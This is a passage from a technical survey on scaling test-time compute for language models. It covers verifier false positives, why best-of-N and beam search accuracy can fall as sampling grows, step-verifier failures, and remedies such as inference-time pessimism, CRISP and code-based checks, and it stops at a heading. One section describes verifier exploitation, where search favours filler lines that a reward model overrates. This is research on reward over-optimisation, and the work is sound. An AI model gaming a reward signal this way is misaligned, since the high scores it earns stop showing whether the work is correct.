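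On a benchmark, the ceiling is the average of the ceilings on the individual problems. Iyengar shows that accuracy approaches this ceiling exponentially fast if f is above some minimum on every problem. If f is close to zero on many problems, accuracy may keep rising slowly for much longer. False positives have little effect at small budgets, because they lower accuracy by at most N times the average f. With ten samples and an average f of 0.001, the loss is at most one percentage point, so a flawed verifier can look perfect when tested with few samples.

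Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by another route. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost, here the generator's distribution into one that favours correct answers. They limit how far the output may depart from the generator's distribution and measure the shortfall from the best result possible within that limit. As the limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is good enough, and finally stays constant. For a program that submits the first accepted candidate, the constant shortfall corresponds to an accuracy of

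p + (1 − p) × (p/s) × (τ − f).

This equals a/s, as substituting the definition of s confirms. It also shows that a verifier with τ = f adds nothing to the generator's accuracy. The difference τ − f, known as Youden's index, is a common summary of a verifier's quality, but it doesn't determine the ceiling. Compare the verifier above with a stricter one that never accepts a wrong candidate but rejects 30% of the correct ones. Both have an index of 0.7. At p = 0.3 they give these accuracies:

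| N | Lenient (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2) | Strict (τ = 0.7, f = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 43% | 38% |
| 4 | 58% | 61% |
| 8 | 65% | 85% |
| 16 | 66% | 98% |

Someone who compared verifiers with only one or two samples would choose the wrong one for a budget of 16 samples. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this problem is general. If a verifier's best-of-N accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any chosen N there are other verifiers whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to it up to that N but approaches 0% or 100% as N grows further. On one GSM8K question in the paper, several verifiers had almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

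### False positives in code tests

The ceiling is easiest to measure on programming tasks, because a longer set of tests can expose incorrect solutions that passed the original tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, as the verifier. They then checked whether solutions were correct using the much longer tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used at least 200 samples per model and task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

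In a typical false positive, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one model's program also converted each number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers, but it would turn 2.5 into 2. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

Stroebl and colleagues used these measurements to test whether a weak model can match a strong one by sampling more. The weak model can't catch up at any budget if the share of its accepted solutions that are correct is below the strong model's single-attempt accuracy, because more samples don't change that share. They found that this share was lower for weaker models on both benchmarks, and for many of them it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks they analysed, fewer than 90% of the accepted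 solutions were correct.

Iyengar's result appears to contradict that of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two measure different rates. Iyengar measures the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, Iyengar's rate rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose the strong model solves 90% of its attempts and the weak one 10%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two rates, wrong programs make up 3% of the strong model's passing programs and 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

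Unlike ordinary unit tests, verifiers that output a score have an adjustable cut-off. Whether they pass a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's may depend on how that cut-off is set. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the cut-off separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

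Stroebl and colleagues also report curves that bend downwards, but these show reward, not accuracy. They assign 1 to a correct submission, a penalty to a wrong one, and 0 to submitting nothing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main test, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

Later accepted solutions are more likely to be wrong because tasks differ in difficulty. In a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. If sampling stops at the first accepted solution, the first attempt produces correct submissions for 56% of tasks and wrong ones for 11%. The second attempt adds 8.5 and 6.1 percentage points, and the third adds 2.8 and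 3.9. By then most easy tasks already have an accepted solution, so the remaining attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. Accuracy never falls, and it levels off at 72%. But if a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

### How choosing the top score can lower accuracy

Best-of-N has no cut-off, and at large N its accuracy depends on how many of the very highest-scoring candidates are correct. Suppose the generator's candidates fall into three score bands, in these proportions:

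| Band | Correct | Wrong | Share correct within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.09 | 74% |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8% |

The solve rate is 30%. The best of N candidates comes from the low band if all N do, which has probability 0.65^N. It comes from the middle band if none is in the top band and at least one is in the middle, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.65^N. If several candidates tie within a band, the program picks one at random. Accuracy is therefore

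0.65^N × 0.05/0.65 + (0.99^N − 0.65^N) × 0.25/0.34.

| N | Best candidate in low band | In middle band | In top band | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 34% | 1% | 30% |
| 4 | 18% | 78% | 4% | 59% |
| 8 | 3% | 89% | 8% | 66% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 85% | 15% | 63% |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 39% |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 6% |

The first few samples help because they make it likely that at least one candidate is in the middle band. After that, each extra sample mainly adds another chance of drawing an overrated wrong solution. At N = 256, accuracy is a fifth of its single-attempt level, even though the candidates almost certainly include a correct one. Iyengar proves that, in general, best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions in the highest band the generator can reach as N grows.

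This verifier would look good in an ordinary evaluation. It scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one 84% of the time, counting a tie as half, and the flaw affects only 1% of candidates. Picking at random from the solutions in both upper bands would remove most of the damage, and accuracy would level off at 0.25/0.35, or 71%. Weighted best-of-N would also be fairly safe because so few candidates are overrated.

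Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) that when an imperfect reward model picks the best of N candidates, true quality falls once N passes a critical value. Snell and colleagues blamed the same effect, verifier exploitation, for the decline of beam search at large budgets. Candidates that the verifier mistakenly scores high displace correct ones.

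Best-of-N selection, which submits the highest-scoring answer, can be more reliable than picking among answers a verifier has accepted, but its reliability can vary by benchmark. Iyengar tested it on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, while a single call to a judge did better, at 46% to 49%.

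### When a higher score is weaker evidence

Dorner and colleagues give a condition under which best-of-N accuracy can't fall. It uses the ROC curve, which plots the verifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off score for accepting a solution is lowered. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. Its slope at any point is the share of all correct solutions that have the cut-off score, divided by the share of all wrong solutions that have it.

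If the slope never increases along the way, the curve is concave, and a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one. Drawing more samples raises the best score, so best-of-N accuracy on that question never falls as N grows. If accuracy does fall on a question, the slope must increase somewhere along the curve, meaning that some higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be right than some lower-scoring ones. In the three-band example, the slope is 0 in the top band, about 6.5 in the middle band and 0.2 in the low band.

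The slope at the very start of the curve also determines the level that accuracy approaches as more candidates are searched. At that level, the odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p) times the slope. This has the same form as the precision ceiling, with τ/f replaced by the ratio at the highest scores. If the slope is 20 and p is 0.3, accuracy approaches about 90%.

The theorem applies to one question at a time and assumes that samples are independent and answers are either right or wrong. To test their formulas, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of a small set of GSM8K questions and had Qwen3 and Llama models score them. The formulas predicted accuracy closely. One Llama verifier's curve was not fully concave, so the concavity condition can fail in practice.

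Noise in the scores doesn't always make accuracy fall, but it can when wrong solutions' scores vary more than correct ones'. If 30% of sampled solutions are correct, with normally distributed scores of mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and wrong solutions' scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, then extremely high scores come mostly from wrong solutions. Best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 75% near 30 samples and drops to about 63% at 1,000. It would take tens of thousands of samples to fall below the 30% accuracy of a single attempt. A fast collapse, like the one in the three-band example, requires a more concentrated group of overrated wrong answers.

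### A predicted limit on beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that noise in the scores limits how wide a search should be. They analyse a single round of beam search, in which a scorer compares n partial solutions. One is correct, and its true quality is Δ higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones. Each score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

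The average score of any one wrong candidate is accurate. But the best of many wrong scores is usually one that got lucky, and it exceeds their true quality by about

σ × √(2 log(n − 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The correct candidate has only one score, so it gets no such bonus on average. Dalal and colleagues expect search to help as long as the bonus is smaller than Δ. Solving for n gives a maximum useful pool of

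1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

At width k, this version of beam search keeps k partial solutions after each round and generates k continuations of each, so the pool has k² candidates.

| Δ/σ | Maximum useful pool | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

If the formula is right, small improvements in the verifier allow much wider searches. Halving the noise raises Δ/σ from 2 to 4 and the maximum pool from 8 to almost 3,000.

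The experiments used widths 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is under the generator, and gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity. The other was the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
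|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Searching by perplexity brought no real gain, while searching with the PRM added 3.4 to 8.9 points. These results are good evidence for improving the scorer before widening the search, but much weaker evidence for the formula. Dalal and colleagues never measured Δ or σ, so they inferred from the results that the useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. At width 4, one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU. They tested no larger width, so they did not observe one at which the PRM stops helping.

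It is also doubtful that inflated scores make search harmful. If Δ were zero, each of the n candidates would be equally likely to score highest, so the correct one would win with probability 1/n. Raising its quality above the others can only increase that chance. Single-sample decoding amounts to a random pick from the pool, so under these assumptions selection is more accurate at every n. For Δ = 2σ, the predicted maximum is 8 candidates, and at that size the top-scoring candidate is correct 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. In a pool of 100, far past the predicted maximum, it is correct 32% of the time, compared with 1%.

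The drop from 71% to 32% comes from assuming that the pool has only one correct candidate regardless of its size, which makes correct candidates rarer in larger pools. If the generator instead has a fixed solve rate, the number of correct candidates grows along with the number of wrong ones, and noise raises the best correct score too. With equal normal noise, the ratio of correct to wrong solutions rises steadily with the score, so the ROC curve is concave and accuracy can't fall as the pool grows, but instead approaches 100%.

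Dalal and colleagues call the single correct candidate the hardest case and describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. That reading is consistent with the mathematics, but it means only that search should help below the limit. It doesn't support their claim that wider search degrades performance above the limit. For small pools, the limit is also lower than their model implies, because the square-root formula overstates the bonus. For seven wrong candidates, the formula gives 1.97σ, while the true average is 1.35σ.

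If the declines of 5.4 and 3.9 points under perplexity are real, they therefore need another explanation. They are at most about 1.5 times their combined standard errors, although a comparison within each subject might be more precise. Wrong paths may have lower perplexity on average, which would make Δ negative, or they may be especially common among the paths with the very lowest perplexity. The second explanation is plausible because text that repeats itself or restates the question is easy to predict.

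Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly at width 1 but wrongly at width 4. The wrong path consistently scored higher, but beam search selects for high scores, so its paths would tend to score higher whether they were right or wrong. Their more useful diagnostic is the gap between the two best scores, which anyone can measure without an answer key. That gap was less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 biology selections, so the choice was almost random.

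### Limiting the influence of the highest scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a bound that does include a fall. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of a chosen target by at most

C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

ε² is the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's own samples. C measures how much the target favours answers that the generator rarely writes. Huang and colleagues call it coverage, but it is different from pass@N. If the target gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator does, C equals 1/p. As N grows, the first term shrinks because good answers become more likely to appear, and the second grows because badly overrated answers also become more likely to appear. The bound is lowest when N is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate verifier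 justifies more samples.

Huang and colleagues also show that accuracy can fall, which an upper bound alone would not establish, by constructing cases in which the loss grows with √N. The errors in these cases affect answers that the generator rarely writes. A wrong answer that appears on average once in 1,000 samples and scores 1 instead of 0 adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error, yet it is more likely than not to be among 1,000 candidates. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' result, because a concave ROC curve rules out such mistakes, while a low average error allows them.

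Their remedy, called inference-time pessimism, samples answers in proportion to a weight instead of taking the maximum:

1. The generator writes N solutions and the verifier scores them.
2. The program finds the number λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these solutions is 1. The setting β controls how cautious the method is.
3. The generator writes further solutions, and the program accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, max(0, (score − λ)/β). It submits the first one it accepts.

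Suppose the low, middle and top bands in the earlier example have scores of 0, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.1. With many samples, λ is 0.52 and the bands' weights are 0, 2.8 and 4.8. The top band makes up 1% of the generator's solutions, so the program submits a solution from it 4.8% of the time and one from the middle band the rest of the time. Accuracy stays at 70% however large N becomes, while best-of-N's accuracy falls to zero.

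The method still depends on β. At β = 0.001, only the top band has a positive weight and accuracy is zero again. Users therefore have to choose β, just as they have to choose N for best-of-N, and the theoretical best value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues report that β is easier to tune than N because adding samples does little harm with their method. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

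All these results concern independent, finished solutions. A guided search selects by score in every round, so rare scoring errors have many more chances to affect the result. With 16 partial solutions per round and 20 rounds, an error that affects 1% of scores occurs at least once in 96% of searches. It does little harm if the PRM scores the next steps correctly, because the search then drops that branch. The damage lasts when the PRM also gives high scores to the continuations of a wrong step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) observes that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step verifier can make standard decoding methods fail badly.

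When guided search keeps wrong solutions that the PRM overrates, the final selection often can't correct the error, because the same PRM usually makes that selection. Most of the wrong solutions that reach the end are ones the PRM has already overrated, so its false positive rate is probably higher among them than among independent samples. Guided search also raises the share of correct candidates, which raises the limit on accuracy. Error rates measured on independent samples are therefore not enough to determine where the accuracy of a guided search will level off.

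## Measured failures of step verifiers under wide search

A step verifier can make a search fail before the final selection by scoring every usable partial solution so low that the search discards them all. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. In their experiments, guided search beat plain sampling when each method produced one finished solution, but fell well behind when each produced 32.

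### Falling behind plain sampling

Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH, as generators and guided beam search with two kinds of verifier. One was a value function trained on 50 to 100 of the generator's own solutions per problem, with only final answers as supervision. The other was a PRM trained on the step labels published with *Math-Shepherd*. The search generated eight continuations of each surviving partial solution, so a search that kept 32 paths scored 256 candidates per round and ended with 32 finished solutions.

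The comparison measured coverage at equal numbers of finished solutions. This favours search, which generates 256 steps per round to finish 32 solutions, compared with 32 steps for plain sampling, and also has to run the verifier. Even a search that keeps one path chooses the best of eight steps in each round, so some of its early lead over a single unguided attempt comes from extra compute.

On MATH, plain sampling caught up with search guided by the value function at four solutions. At 32 solutions, value-guided search was about 20 points behind plain sampling, and PRM-guided search was nearly 30 behind. On the easier GSM8K, the gaps at 32 solutions were about 10 and 5 points, respectively. This table shows search's coverage minus plain sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level. In the last two rows, the training data excluded the level being tested.

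| Problems | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
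| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Unfamiliar problems widened the gap at 32 solutions by 6.5 and 8.9 points for the value function, but by only 2.3 and 1.3 points for the PRM, or two or three problems on each level. The gap grows much more with difficulty, though part of that growth probably comes from how the gap is measured. Both methods solve most easy problems within 32 attempts, which leaves little room for a gap, while on hard problems plain sampling keeps finding new solutions.

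Lower coverage doesn't always mean fewer correct submissions. A search that settles on the right path may end with 32 nearly identical correct solutions, which makes the final choice easy, while plain sampling may produce one correct solution that the selector misses. Yu and colleagues did not compare submitted answers. Their result matters most for formal proofs and well-tested code, where a checker can pick out the one correct candidate.

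### How the search loses the right path

Yu and colleagues examined failed searches in which the value function kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They called a candidate usable if at least one of 16 completions (four on GSM8K) reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some round had no usable candidate, and to the verifier if usable candidates existed but the search dropped all of them. Across six combinations of generator and test set, they attributed 77% to 89% of the failures to the verifier.

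These labels are rough. If the generator succeeds one time in twenty from a given position, there is a 44% chance that all 16 completions fail, so the labels miss some usable candidates. A lucky completion can also make a hopeless candidate look usable. But the labels would have to be wrong very often for the generator to be the main cause of failure.

Generating more candidates did not solve the problem. In a separate test of only the first round, the share of problems with at least one usable step kept growing as the number of candidate first steps increased to 256, but the share for which the verifier kept a usable step rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Failures were most common when few candidates were usable, which is when good guidance would help most.

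The paper tests two ways to rely less on the verifier. The first chooses which candidates to keep at random, giving higher-scoring ones a higher probability, and a temperature setting controls how strongly the scores count. The second completes each candidate once, has the same verifier score the finished solution, and blends that score with the candidate's own. The table shows, for DeepSeekMath, how many percentage points each change added to the share of selection rounds that kept a usable candidate.

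| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Blend, equal weights | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished solution's score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

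At temperature 10, the scores hardly affect which candidates survive. For scores between 0 and 1, the best candidate is at most 1.1 times as likely to survive as the worst. Yet this almost random choice of eight candidates kept a usable one more often than the verifier's top eight did. A likely reason is that the top eight resemble one another and fail together. If eight of the 64 candidates are usable, a purely random choice of eight includes at least one of them 68% of the time.

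However, the test measures only whether a usable candidate survives a single round, so it doesn't show that random selection is a good search method. Selecting at random in every round would remove the guidance that produced the gains at small budgets. Yu and colleagues did not test whether either change raised the coverage of a whole search. Particle filtering provides better evidence for softening the selection, because it beat beam search in complete runs.

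Finishing every candidate also takes much more computation. For ten-step solutions and 64 candidates per round, it adds 2,880 steps to the 640 that beam search generates. This method worked best when the candidate's own score had no weight. Since the same verifier scored the finished solutions, this suggests that it judged them more accurately than unfinished ones.

### What exploited verifiers reward

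The experiments with PaLM 2-S*, in which beam search fell behind best-of-N at large budgets, produced some clear examples of verifier exploitation. In one problem with three invented units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. Beam search reached the right answer, 40, in a step that scored 0.87. It then kept adding lines repeating the answer or stating that the problem was finished, and several scored between 0.90 and 0.92.

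These scores make sense because the PRM in those experiments was a value function, and a filler line doesn't change a solution's chance of success once it has reached the right answer. In an unfinished solution, however, a filler line leaves the score unchanged while a real step may lower it, so a search that keeps the highest scores can end up selecting filler over real work. Other searches with PaLM 2-S* had the opposite problem and produced solutions of only one or two steps.

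Liu and colleagues found that one PRM was biased toward short solutions by running beam search twice on the same problem, with the same generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a different PRM each time. The task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With a PRM trained on solutions from a Mistral model, the search used 890 tokens and returned 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. The step that presented 660 as a number made of 0s and 2s scored 0.87, the highest score in the solution. With a PRM trained on solutions from a DeepSeek model, the search used 2,419 tokens and rejected several numbers before it found the correct answer, 2220.

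This is only one problem, but the difference in length was consistent. With the same generator and nominal budget, searches with the DeepSeek-trained PRM used nearly twice as many tokens. Both PRMs started from the same base model, which suggests that their training data caused the difference. The DeepSeek solutions averaged 333 tokens and the Mistral solutions 237. Two verifiers compared at the same number of sampled solutions can therefore have a nearly twofold difference in compute.

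### Verifiers trained on another model's solutions

A PRM learns what good and bad steps look like from the solutions in its training data. If another generator phrases its steps differently or makes different mistakes, the PRM has to score text unlike its training data. A human-labelled PRM failed in this way on solutions from PaLM 2-S*, apparently because GPT-4 had written the PRM's training solutions.

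Liu and colleagues tested several open PRMs on generators whose solutions were not in the PRMs' training data. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, searches guided by the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and the Mistral- and DeepSeek-trained PRMs were often less accurate than majority voting. Best-of-N usually did better than search with these verifiers, which would make sense if search repeats the verifier's misjudgements in every round.

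But the Skywork and Qwen PRMs were not trained on Llama-3.1 solutions either, and searches with them improved considerably as the budget grew, so a mismatch doesn't always cause failure. Their mathematical base models may have helped, as may Qwen's filtered labels. Liu and colleagues also found correct steps with low scores and incorrect steps with high scores on MATH problems, which were familiar from training.

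Yu and colleagues' experiments leave the same uncertainty. Their value function was trained on the generator's own solutions, while their PRM was trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, and the PRM-guided search fell further behind on MATH. They had tried to reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the generator on solutions from that dataset, and they suspect that noisy and missing step labels caused the poorer result instead. Separating these causes would require training PRMs with the same base model and labelling method on different generators' solutions, then testing each PRM on solutions from every generator.

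### Overruling the majority on easy problems

Wide sampling can also fail when the verifier only ranks finished solutions. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with majority voting on problems grouped by how often the generator solved them in ten attempts. It solved level 1 problems nine or ten times and level 5 problems at most once. These are the results on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B and 128 solutions per problem.

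| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, PRM | Best-of-128, outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 71.1% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 133 | 5.3% | 21.8% | 17.3% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 67.8% |

Compared with majority voting, the PRM lost 41 problems on the first three levels and gained 25 on the last two. This is partly because the levels were defined by how often the generator solves each problem. If it solves a problem nine times out of ten, a majority vote is almost certain to be right, so another method can hardly do better. On level 5, the vote is almost certain to be wrong, so another method can hardly do worse. But the pattern also appears with MATH's own difficulty levels, which don't depend on the generator. The PRM was 14 points behind the vote on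 the easiest level and 9 points ahead on the hardest.

The harm to easy problems was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the PRM was 1.4 points behind the vote on level 1 and ahead on every other level, and it raised overall accuracy from 83.2% to 87.8%. On 200 problems from OlympiadBench, with 32 solutions each, it matched or beat the vote on every level. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models hinder reasoning on simple problems, but for this PRM the evidence is strong only on MATH.

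Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard problems. This is consistent with the table, because they compared search with plain sampling's coverage, while the table compares it with a majority vote. A majority vote is easy to beat on hard problems, but coverage is harder to beat because it needs only one correct solution, and a verifier may prune the rare path that leads to one.

### Rare wrong answers

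Li and colleagues also counted how often the selected answer changed from right to wrong as the number of samples grew. This happened more often with reward models than with majority voting. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples, while coverage kept rising. Since accuracy did not fall, changes from wrong to right must have roughly balanced those from right to wrong.

They then looked at the highest-scoring wrong solution for each problem. Its answer usually appeared fewer than five times among all the samples. They suggest that reward models misjudge rare solutions because the training data contains few similar ones. That is plausible, but the low counts alone don't prove it. If a generator produces 40 wrong solutions with 35 different answers, the top-scoring one will probably have a rare answer even if the verifier doesn't score rare answers higher.

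The same study found that raising the generator's temperature steadily lowered best-of-N accuracy, while majority voting and coverage stayed stable until the temperature passed about 0.9. Monte Carlo tree search worked best with about five branches per node and a depth of three to five, and got worse when the tree was wider or deeper. A higher temperature adds variety by making unlikely text more common, including unusual mistakes. Beam search benefits from a different kind of variety, in which separate subtrees stop one opening from replacing all the others.

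The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, called CRISP, groups solutions by their final answers and uses the groups to guide further sampling. With a PRM, it works as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 complete solutions. If they all have the same answer, the program submits it.
2. Otherwise, the program adds up the normalised scores of the solutions that share an answer.
3. It takes the best solution from each of the two groups with the highest totals and keeps only the opening steps.
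4. The generator writes new complete solutions from these openings, and the program adds them to the pool.
5. The program repeats stages 2 to 4 with longer openings, up to a set depth, and submits the answer with the highest total.

The second stage is the same calculation as in weighted best-of-N, but CRISP also uses the totals to choose which openings the generator continues.

On MATH, with Qwen2.5-3B and a Skywork PRM, CRISP averaged 76.8% over five runs, compared with 71.4% for MCTS, 69.8% for beam search, 68.6% for weighted best-of-N and 65.2% for ordinary best-of-N. It came first in every run. Best-of-N ranged from 61% to 70% across runs, so a single run could easily give a misleading ranking. In a separate comparison of token use and time on MATH, CRISP used about 11,500 tokens per problem, the same as best-of-N and less than half as many as beam search. It took 91 seconds, compared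 with 59 for best-of-N and 269 for beam search.

In separate tests, accuracy fell from 78% to 75% without grouping by answer, and to 72% when the method built new solutions step by step instead of completing them from an opening, so grouping was not the main source of the gain. Li and colleagues also explored settings on GSM8K and MATH, two of the benchmarks in their main results, so the lead may be somewhat smaller on new problems. Even so, this is better evidence than Yu and colleagues offer for their remedies, because it is based on the accuracy of submitted answers. Like any form of voting, the method needs answers that a program can group.

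### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In all these coverage and accuracy figures, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check the reasoning. The "false positives" in their title are solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and the term does not refer to a verifier's false positive rate. Annotators looked for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and ignored slips that did not affect the answer.

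In one solution, the generator estimated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. In another, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct outlined an approach to a competition problem, did none of the calculations, and gave the right answer.

The audit covered best-of-N and weighted best-of-N with an outcome reward model on 90 AIME problems, and two PRM-guided methods, DVTS and MCTS, on 100 MATH problems. As the number of candidates grew, the share of right answers generally rose, and so did the share that also had sound reasoning. But some right answers still had flawed reasoning at every budget and with every method. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder benchmarks, and the general-purpose Llama models produced more of it than the specialised Qwen ones.

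Coverage fell the most when Wang and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning. Judged by final answers alone, coverage on AIME was far above best-of-N accuracy, but the stricter count made the gap much smaller because it excluded correct guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Language models guess better than that, and some may remember published answers.

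Yu and colleagues counted any solution with the right final answer as correct, so some of plain sampling's lead at 32 solutions, especially on hard problems, may come from flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. If the PRM correctly pruned such a solution before it finished, this counted against the search. Finding out how much of the lead is real would require checking the solutions' reasoning.

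Wang and colleagues used their hand-labelled solutions to test whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o could automate that check, and none reliably spotted the flawed ones.

### Checking calculations with code

Programs can catch some mistakes that would otherwise require a better learned verifier. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) adds such a check before the verifier scores a solution. A small language model writes Python code for the calculations in the solution, an interpreter runs it, and the model compares the output with the solution's result. The system rejects solutions that fail, and a PRM or a verifier that writes out its reasoning scores the rest. Weighted best-of-N then picks the answer.

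If a filter's errors are independent of the verifier's, and it passes 95% of correct solutions and half of the wrong ones, the formula for the precision ceiling implies that adding the filter multiplies the odds that an accepted solution is right by 1.9, an increase that drawing more samples can't achieve.

Kang and colleagues tested the method with three generators of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters and up to 64 solutions per problem. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B with the filter and a small PRM scored higher than a single attempt by Llama-3.1-8B. Among verifiers that write out their reasoning, a 1-billion-parameter model with the filter beat an 8-billion-parameter one without it. Gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the verifiers already worked fairly well.

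The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, and on problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest level. Code can confirm that a calculation was done correctly without showing that the problem called for it. In the fraction problem from the start, attempt C sets up the wrong equation and then solves it correctly, so code that follows its reasoning would reproduce 14/11, and the filter would accept the attempt. The filter also discards some correct solutions, which the later stages can't recover.

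The filter's relative overhead depends on the verifier. A solution took about 574 tokens on average, the code check 611, and a written verification 4,431. Adding the filter to written verification increases the tokens used for checking by 14%, and it still improved accuracy after Kang and colleagues adjusted for the extra tokens. But a PRM writes no text, so adding the filter to a PRM roughly doubles the number of generated tokens. A fair comparison would give the PRM alone about twice as many solutions. The experiments also cover only finished solutions, so they don't show whether checking each step with code would stop a guided search from dropping the right path.

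### Newer generators

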